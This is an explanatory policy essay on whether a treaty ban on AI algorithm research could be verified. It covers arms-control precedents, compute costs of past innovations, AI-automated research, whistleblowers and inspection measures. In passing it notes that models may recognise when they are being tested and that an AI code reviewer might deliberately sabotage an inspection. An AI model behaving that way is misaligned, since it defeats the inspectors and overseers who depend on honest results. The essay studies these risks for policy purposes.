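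This rule errs mainly by forbidding too much. Bug fixes and new safety techniques would have to wait for approval, although the earlier draft would allow advance approval of some small changes to a run. Someone would also have to decide when a modified method becomes a new one. Companies keep many of their current methods secret, so a public list would either disclose them or force the companies to stop using them. The rule would still miss methods that people discover and use entirely on chips that inspectors do not see.

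Inspectors could also test models for signs of prohibited improvements. A model may contain one if it performs better than its declared compute and methods can explain. Inspectors would need to predict accurately how well the model should perform, and Scher notes that researchers have no strong basis for such predictions. If predictions were accurate to within a factor of two in effective compute, a laboratory could hide about seven and a half months of discoveries within the margin of error, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. A permitted change in post-training could also set off a false alarm. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes their scores less reliable, and a laboratory running a secret project would not submit its models. Scher concludes that an unexplained gain can show only that further investigation is needed.

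The list of approved methods is the strongest reason to doubt that prohibited research is hard to define. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, points out that arms control can apply at any stage from research to use. An approved list applies the rule when a method is used in a large training run rather than when it is discovered, so an inspector can compare the code with the list. Research done on paper or on a few chips would still depend on the vaguer wording of Article VIII.

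### Two scales from arms control

Telling permitted from prohibited work has long been difficult in arms control. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies to explain why states manage to limit some and not others, rating each on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see much besides what they came to check, so inspection exposes more of the host's secrets. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail.

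Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But the technology has few uses outside power stations and nuclear weapons, and it is usually kept separate from other industry, so a foreign inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or pharmaceutical companies. States have therefore accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. Civilian and military uses of biotechnology are just as hard to distinguish, since a fermenter can make vaccines or biological agents, but biotechnology has spread through medicine, farming and industry since the 1950s. An inspector looking for weapons may therefore see a company's most valuable secrets.

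For AI, the first scale has to measure how easily inspectors can tell permitted work from prohibited work, which may both be civilian.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Low | Low |
| Biotechnology since the 1950s | Low | High in civilian life, low in armed forces |
| AI chips | High for a large cluster, low for what it computes | High |
| AI algorithms | Low, often even with the code in hand | High |

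Limits on chips are not clearly easy to verify either. In a brief illustration outside their main study, Vaynman and Volpe rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, the same ratings as the dead zone. They add that states have had little reason to limit such general-purpose technologies, so the lack of treaties on them proves little. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which compares AI with earlier arms control, places large AI clusters uneasily between missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are visible industrial sites, but a single one may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies in the same week.

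The same training method can produce a chatbot, a fraud detector or a drone's navigation system, and algorithms have no visible site to inspect. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a summary of a talk by Vaynman and Volpe, puts general-purpose AI models in the "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

Computing power and algorithms differ more in how secrecy affects verification than in their ratings. Daley argues that designers of verification should separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. This is at least partly possible with chips, since an inspector can count them without learning how a company trains its models. It is harder with algorithms, because the code that would prove compliance is often what the company needs to keep secret.

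### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Politics had a large part in that omission, so the treaty does not show that research in a widely used science is impossible to verify. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the negotiators left verification out deliberately because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspections. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military use, and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. The Soviet government went on to invest heavily in a secret programme. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had judged Soviet intentions better.

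Governments later spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added site inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The American biotechnology industry had also opposed inspections.

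People who followed the talks disagree about how much the American decision mattered. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argues that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some states had wanted to weaken the convention all along. But the Arms Control Association reported that no other country at the talks that summer withheld support. It also quoted Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy under President Clinton, as saying that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. An evaluation co-written by the British academics Dando and Sims rejected the American arguments as illogical and incorrect.

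Negotiations continue in a working group set up in 2022, which has its last scheduled session from 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had settled most of the text by August, although Italy's ambassador warned that the process could implode without a final agreement. The passages on verification concern what future discussions might cover, so even a final agreement would not create an inspectorate.

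The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample. It has intrusive inspections, even though chemical plants are also hard to tell apart and chemistry is at least as widespread in industry. Vaynman and Volpe explain that by the 1990s chemical companies were used to close regulation and had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, so governments could persuade them to accept inspectors. AI companies today are more like the biotechnology companies, with fast-moving research and valuable secrets. They might resist inspections less if a halt lasted long enough for those secrets to lose their value, but a treaty would need inspections from its first day.

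### What a government cannot take back

Wherever a treaty draws the line between permitted and prohibited research, officials will sometimes misclassify a project. If a government mistakenly allows too many chips, it can correct the error by switching them off, moving them to a monitored site or destroying them. Under the earlier draft, even broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had supervised and certified their destruction. Chips also go out of use without intervention, typically within a few years.

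Nobody can certify that a published method has been destroyed, because readers may already have built it into their own software. A discovery might be contained only before publication, while few people know of it. MIRI's draft therefore requires each government to set up a secure channel through which researchers can report prohibited results they reach by accident. Scher warns that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect even before publication, because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

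The research controls division has a reason to forbid too much, because wrongly approving a paper is harder to correct than wrongly blocking one. If it wrongly blocks a paper, it can release the paper later, though the research is delayed. If it wrongly approves one, the only remedy is to tighten the limits on computing power. Suppose an approved method cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower its ban on training runs from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five. More universities and small companies would then come under inspection, even though they had no part in the research.

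Governments can reduce computing power below its present level by removing chips. A research ban can slow the improvement of algorithms but cannot reverse it, because a covert project could still use everything researchers had published before the treaty took effect.

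## What it takes to discover a better algorithm

A ban on research can slow the improvement of algorithms only if governments that break it run a real risk of being caught. The argument's third premise is that they would not, because discovering a better algorithm requires little that an outsider could see. Research takes chips for experiments and people who know what to try, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work. Chips leave the most physical evidence, so the risk of being caught depends heavily on how many chips a discovery requires.

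### The cost of 36 past discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 improvements in pre-training. Barnett, who works at MIRI, started with Llama 3, from the American company Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models of their time, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett listed methods the developers had used in these two models and three of their predecessors. These are not always the methods other researchers cite most.

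For each method, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The total includes side experiments in which researchers remove one part of a model to learn what it contributes. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, since some methods need many chips for only a short time. The table gives six of the 36 methods, with hardware speed converted to H100-equivalents.

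| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the weights during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
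| ZeRO | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

The Transformer was developed on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as an H100. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all the experiments in the paper in 28 hours. ZeRO is one of nine innovations that used a negligible number of operations. Most methods of this kind do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model, but testing can still take a lot of hardware.

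Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used slightly more than doubled each year. Over the same period, a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed each year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting cheaper chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a cap on computing power. One cap allowed each project as many operations as OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. Another allowed each project eight H100 chips. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Eight H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. MIRI's draft treaty would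 let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. By this measure, the treaty's chip limit would have left at least half of the innovations within reach of an ordinary university department.

### What a list of past innovations leaves out

In some ways, the method underestimates how much computing power discovery took. Published papers rarely report failed experiments. Barnett counts the work that introduced an idea, but not the earlier research it built on or the later tests showing that it still worked in larger models. The list also leaves out unpublished discoveries by companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which often used far more chips.

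Discovery can also take less compute than the researchers used, because they had plenty of chips by the standards of their day and little reason to use them sparingly. A team under a cap could run its chips for longer, abandon weak ideas sooner or concentrate on ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett's totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute the researchers used, but a more careful team could have needed less.

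The upward trend is the best reason to expect a cap to work better in future. If it continued to 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, with the FLOP figure excluding innovations that needed negligible computation. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress. A thousand H100s is more than 60 times the limit on unmonitored clusters in MIRI's draft. The draft also bans any single training run above 10^24 FLOP, but Barnett's figure adds up all the experiments in a paper. A laboratory could use 10^24 FLOP on a thousand small runs without breaking the rule. It is also unclear how much of the increase is necessary, because the number of operations in Barnett's data rises with the hardware available, and researchers who get more chips tend to use them.

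A larger problem is that Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight. A cap that blocks half of them might remove nearly all of the benefit or hardly any of it, depending on which half.

### Why small experiments mislead

Josephson (2025) examines the value of algorithmic innovations in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed language models published since about 2017 and sorted their improvements into two classes. Compute-independent improvements help small models and continue to help as models grow. Compute-dependent improvements are useful only at large scale, and they do little for small models or even harm them.

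The team then added several improvements to a small version of GPT-2 and measured how much extra compute the unimproved model would have needed to predict text equally well. Three compute-independent methods, including FlashAttention, together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training. By contrast, the literature Josephson reviewed puts the Transformer's gains at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from algorithms so far. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also reports experiments in which new algorithms saved more as compute grew.

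If Josephson is right, the innovations that a small cluster can test may be worth much less than one would expect from their number. Yet the Transformer is also among the entries in Barnett's table that took the least compute. The first experiments used about as much as one modern chip can provide in a day, and other developers showed how valuable the design was by building much larger models with it. Similarly, researchers tested multi-query attention in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew. A small secret group could make a discovery of this kind and fail to recognise its value.

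The 99% figure should be treated with some caution. Josephson's team trained models of only 165 million parameters (adjustable weights), so its estimates for large models come from other people's papers. The team measured how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, and left out post-training. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so one invention accounts for most of the result, and the next important one might not resemble it.

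Scher cites the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who have described how many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. A laboratory therefore usually tests a promising idea at several sizes, dropping it if the gain shrinks from one size to the next and paying for a larger test if the gain holds. Each larger test uses more chips and electricity, so an inspector has a better chance of noticing it.

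People disagree about how large a laboratory's experiments must be to discover better algorithms. Tom Davidson, whose objection Josephson discusses, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and points out that algorithms have kept improving even though few groups in the world can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects that eight chips would miss.

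Inspection is difficult under both positions. Even 950 H100s need only about as much power as an ordinary factory, and a few hundred are easier to hide. Validation at this scale would be a serious obstacle for a few academics working illegally, but a minor one for a government that had kept several thousand chips off the register. Scher expects the academics to make slow progress unless they find an entirely new approach. The need for large experiments therefore weakens the third premise mainly for private groups, while the covert projects that most worry rival governments could still run them undetected.

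The same disagreement affects what to expect from American export controls. Barnett concludes that they are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for it. Josephson expects the controls to hinder the largest discoveries without stopping the rest. Both could cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek made up much of the difference with better algorithms. But 2.8 million chip-hours still means 2,000 chips running for two months, and according to Josephson, the most valuable of DeepSeek's improvements work best at scale.

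### How a limit on chips slows research

How far a limit on chips also slows the search for better algorithms depends on what else research needs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the assumption that experiment compute is the only input that matters:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, improves. X is the compute a developer spends on experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If X grows at a steady rate for long enough, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

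In a simple case, freezing experiment compute changes the growth of algorithmic efficiency from exponential to linear, even though research continues. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so suppose that λ and β both equal 1. Algorithmic efficiency, A, then triples every year while experiment compute does the same. If an agreement stops the growth of compute when A equals 1, A keeps rising by about 1.1 a year, its rate at the time of the freeze. After five years it reaches about 6.5, whereas it would have reached 243 on the old trend.

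Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model's main assumption is open to challenge. It rules out the possibility that better or more numerous researchers, human or artificial, could speed up progress with a fixed number of chips. In their empirical test, they compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a steady relation between training compute and the length of the tasks a model can complete. This supports their account of training, but it does not settle whether the assumption is right, because it provides no evidence about how experiments produce new algorithms.

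An appendix adds human staff as a second input. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small partly because more training compute still improves models directly, regardless of the algorithms. Staff matter more for progress in algorithms alone. With the appendix's values, a company whose compute had stopped growing but whose staff still increased 1.6-fold a year would eventually improve its algorithms by about 35% a year.

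The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a less drastic estimate. In its model, ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times more research effort, so algorithms at first improve 2.5 times as fast. The estimate is based on interviews and surveys of researchers. It holds the number and quality of researchers fixed and applies to changes around the amount of compute that laboratories have now. If the relation also held for large cuts, a project with a tenth of a leading company's experiment compute would improve algorithms at about 40% of the company's speed.

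| Share of experiment compute that remains | Initial research speed if compute is the only input (λ = 1) | Initial research speed on the AI Futures Project's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 16% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 6% |

Nobody has tested either relation on a thousandfold cut, and the columns differ most where a covert project would probably be. At 0.1% of the usual speed, its research would be nearly worthless. At 6%, it would take 16 years to achieve what a leading company achieves in one, though some of its work might turn out to be unusually productive. A covert project would probably also have fewer experts, which would slow it further.

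These figures apply only if the chips stop doing experiments. An agreement that banned the largest training runs but left the chips with their owners could have the opposite effect, because hardware built for those runs would become free for research. Something like this happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August 2026. After early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, the company required that model to run in a more secure environment. In the following week, researchers' use of compute for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). To slow research, a treaty would have to remove chips or control what they do between large runs.

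### How many people can do the work

There are fewer people who can advance the best AI models than there are chips. Scher reports estimates ranging from thousands (the technical staff of leading AI companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and all employees of AI chip makers). He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure because the necessary skills are rare.

A group of that size is small enough for governments to list most of its members by name. If it had 20,000 members, interviewing each for two hours a year would take 40,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 22 inspectors. Inspectors could also notice when several specialists in the same subject left their jobs and stopped publishing. Governments could not keep such a list of the tens of millions of people who can write software.

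A covert project would need only a small part of this population, though, and how small can be roughly estimated from a public contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, treats the contest as a record of progress in algorithms. Since May 2024 the time has fallen from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 compounded 1% gains, so at that rate it took about 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's time.

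METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, METR also warns that what helps a model of 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Still, a few capable people and one server have been enough to produce large gains at small scale, and a government could recruit such a team from a single university.

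The law would deter many others. Scher guesses that criminalizing research would reduce the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as investors withdrew and most researchers obeyed. He calls the figure speculative. We can infer little from it about a state that deliberately breaks the agreement, since that state can promise its own researchers immunity.

### AI systems as researchers

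Watching a small number of experts helps only as long as research depends on them. In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the work that human researchers did. No leading company had fully automated its research by late 2026, but the companies' own measurements show that they are quickly getting closer.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI labour for every day of human labour. In a November report, OpenAI estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing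 the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the overall rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26% of the company's measured research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Leading a task means completing most of it from a brief instruction, with a person overseeing the result. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

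People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited human colleagues with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. According to Infobae, some of them described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

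AI agents that do research also have trouble moving from small experiments to large ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI agents worked on an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

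A government running a covert project could use AI models as researchers. With one capable model, it could run as many copies as its chips allow, so it would have fewer human experts to recruit and fewer people who might talk. Inspectors would learn less from a list of specialists, and chips would become the main input they could hope to see. Even chips might not reveal much because, as Scher points out, smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

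In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips that would otherwise have been idle. That is equivalent to 42 chips running continuously for the two weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, only 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need about five weeks to do the same work.

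Automation makes research easier to inspect when a laboratory cooperates. Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI workers than of people. Business Today reports that Anthropic already runs every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform through an automated monitor before the action takes effect. An agreement could let outside inspectors use such monitoring at declared laboratories, but it would not help them find undeclared ones.

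### Whether compute still holds research back

If AI systems can supply almost unlimited research labour, the effect of a chip limit on algorithm research depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. If labour and experiments are strong complements, a thousand brilliant researchers sharing eight chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

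Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got two contradictory answers. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In an alternative that accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, they are almost perfect complements. The data on companies' research compute and wages were too limited to show which result is right. The answer depends on whether researchers need experiments close to the scale of the leading models, which is also the point on which Davidson and Josephson disagree.

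The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. IFP, an American think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026. But METR had access to stronger models that Anthropic had not released.

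METR also looked for obstacles likely to hold back further progress within 12 months, including a shortage of compute for experiments, and found no significant ones. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more information, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning. OpenAI describes compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as AI removes other obstacles.

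Faster progress at Anthropic is compatible with a large role for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive researchers must be to double the overall pace. Part of the progress comes from training compute, whose growth has not sped up, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and growth in experiment compute has not sped up either, labour productivity must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff, when asked informally, estimated their gain at about 12 times.

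A company with abundant chips can make that exchange more easily than a covert project can. If we again assume that experiment compute and research labor matter equally, a project with a hundredth of a leading company's experiment compute would need researchers a hundred times as productive to keep up. If those researchers were AI systems, they would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

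## How a limit on research could be checked

A government that hides a few hundred chips and a loyal team of specialists might run a forbidden research programme for years. Its rivals would depend on whatever checks a treaty gave them, and the argument's fourth premise is that checks on research give weaker assurance than checks on chips. Scher's paper lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on AI research and ranks them by his informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He notes that five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher works for MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. When he presented the paper at a workshop in 2026, he described it as early work, and nobody has tried the measures on a ban of this kind.

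Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state may have secret data centres and excellent security. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is very good at AI but generally obeys the law. An academic or a small group may continue the research out of conviction, with little equipment. A check that works well against one can be useless against another.

### What a passed inspection is worth

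An inspection reassures a rival more if it would catch more cheats. Suppose 100 governments have signed a research ban and 10 of them are secretly breaking it. Inspectors examine all 100, and every honest government passes.

| | Check that catches 90% of cheats | Check that catches 30% of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest governments that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Cheating governments that pass | 1 | 7 |
| Chance that a government that passed is cheating | 1/91 ≈ 1% | 7/97 ≈ 7% |

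Before the inspection, there was a 10% chance that any one of these governments was cheating. Passing the stronger check lowers that chance to about 1%. Passing the weaker check lowers it only to about 7%, which would hardly change a rival's plans.

If the attempts were independent, inspectors who repeated the weaker check six times would miss about 12% of cheats (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). But a laboratory that escaped the first attempt because nobody knew its address would escape the next five for the same reason. Nobody knows the real catch rate of any check on AI research.

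### Finding covert projects

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. An insider can reveal that the project exists, where it is and who runs it. His model is the reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) has a similar scheme in Article X. It would protect informants and their families, offer them asylum and travel documents, and void any contract that forbids a person to report a violation. AI companies have used restrictive contracts. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign very broad promises not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. When the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI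 apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

The best evidence on how whistleblowing works comes from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined a random sample of well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Even so, continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, and in two cases it lasted 26 and 38 years. Three years is longer than the one or two extra years of safety research that Amodei hopes a slowdown would provide.

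Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. A reward office also has to find the useful reports among many others. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful tips. It leaves out wrongdoing that nobody reported, so it probably makes whistleblowing look more reliable than it is. Nearly three-quarters of the cases also took place in the United States, where an informant can go to a newspaper or a court. A scientist in a secret military laboratory in a more repressive country has fewer options.

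A project is much more likely to be exposed when many people know about it. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 500 people would almost certainly be exposed within the year. With 50 people the chance would be about 40%, and with five people about 5%. A government that replaces human researchers with AI systems therefore reduces the number of people who could report the project.

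Intelligence agencies could look for projects that no insider reports. They might intercept communications, notice specialists being hired in secret, or follow payments for rented chips. Arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 set a strong precedent by accepting monitoring by satellites and other national means and forbidding each side to interfere with it. Scher still expects AI research to be harder to find than earlier weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few of them. People who break the ban openly would be easier to catch. Some might publish their results out of conviction, and inspectors could look for these in the scientific literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does for nuclear work.

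Officials could interview people likely to know about restricted research. Under Article IX of MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would question researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work on related ones, and would track where they are employed. Under the earlier draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, officials would also track the researchers' whereabouts. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. An interviewer might notice that a specialist cannot account for the past two years, or that three former colleagues describe the same job differently.

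But Article IX lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview, to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. If that government runs the covert project, the researcher must answer questions in front of their employer. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this problem. The CIA and the NSA, the American agency for electronic intelligence, require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests screen people reliably. Scher would use a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

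Under Article X of the draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and could face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block a search of its own territory. States have no right to refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state has ever requested one.

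The 24 hours show why the fourth premise is plausible for covert work. Nobody can empty a building of several thousand chips in a day without being seen, especially since, under the draft, officials can watch the site and inspect vehicles that leave. A research team, however, can erase its files in minutes. Its members may have left notes and test results elsewhere, as Scher hopes, but inspectors would first have to learn where to look.

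### Watching declared laboratories

Companies that had worked on advanced AI would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring, but could keep serving their existing models to customers. Scher ranks automated code review first among the ways to monitor these companies. An AI system would read the code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations. Inspectors might learn that a program contains a new training algorithm without seeing the program. Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws.

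Automated review would be good at catching careless or unauthorised work inside a company that is trying to comply. It would miss code that employees keep on a private computer. Inspectors would also need proof that the company had submitted everything, and they would have to trust the reviewing AI. A clever programmer might trick the AI, or the AI might deliberately sabotage the inspection, a possibility Scher takes seriously.

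Resident auditors could ask about things that never appear in the code. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Article IX would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations, including former AI laboratories. An auditor could sit in on meetings, talk to staff over lunch and ask why a team had doubled in size. The job would require more judgement than at a reactor, where inspectors compare what they see with detailed technical rules. Auditors also could not observe research done outside the laboratory. Scher suggests that the riskiest teams might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices, but researchers could still develop ideas in their heads after leaving work.

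Other measures are cheaper and could support the auditors.

| Measure | What it could reveal or prevent | Main weakness | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions | A secret project, if one of them refuses to sign | A disciplined violator can arrange the signatures | Executives' personal certification of financial reports under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act |
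| Registration of research plans in advance | Accidental violations | Officials must predict where the research will lead | Ethics review of studies on people |
| Monitoring software on work computers | Files, messages and programs related to banned research | Staff can use other devices | Corporate and government security software |
| Digitally signed records of all code | Later changes to the record | Code that never entered the record | Declarations and facility records under the Chemical Weapons Convention |

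Registration also prevents a laboratory from claiming that it did not know its work was banned, because it must submit its plans for approval. If inspectors later find banned work, either officials approved it by mistake or the laboratory evaded registration, which is itself a serious violation.

Together, these checks might give fairly strong assurance that a company is obeying the limit if it has hundreds of employees, outside investors and a business to lose. Research at such a company may not be much harder to monitor than a data centre, where inspectors also rely on declarations, access and cooperation. A government could still ask a declared company to lend a few experts to a covert project. Auditors might notice their absence if they knew the staff well.

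### Reviewing training runs for new methods

Scher's most promising measure is reviewing training code on monitored clusters, which catches a discovery when someone uses it at scale. Scher would consider extending the review from the medium-sized runs in MIRI's draft to all training on monitored chips.

The operator would first submit the code for a planned run. A reviewer, probably automated, would compare it with methods that were public before the ban or that inspectors have since approved. Any unfamiliar method that could improve advanced AI would prompt questions about its origin. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the operator ran the reviewed code. If they repeated part of the computation to do this, as Scher and Thiergart propose, the review would depend on the same unfinished technology as other checks on chip use.

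An inspection after training would probably come too late. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that present techniques do not let outsiders reliably verify a model's inner workings. An inspector who receives only the finished model may be able to tell that it is unusually capable, but not which method made it so.

The review matters even where a treaty limits the size of training runs. A covert team might find a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a tenth. Without the review, a friendly company could use the method in a legal run of 10^24 FLOP and get the results of a run of 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. The legal run would take about three days at a monitored site with 10,000 H100s. With the review, the team would have to train the model on its own hidden chips.

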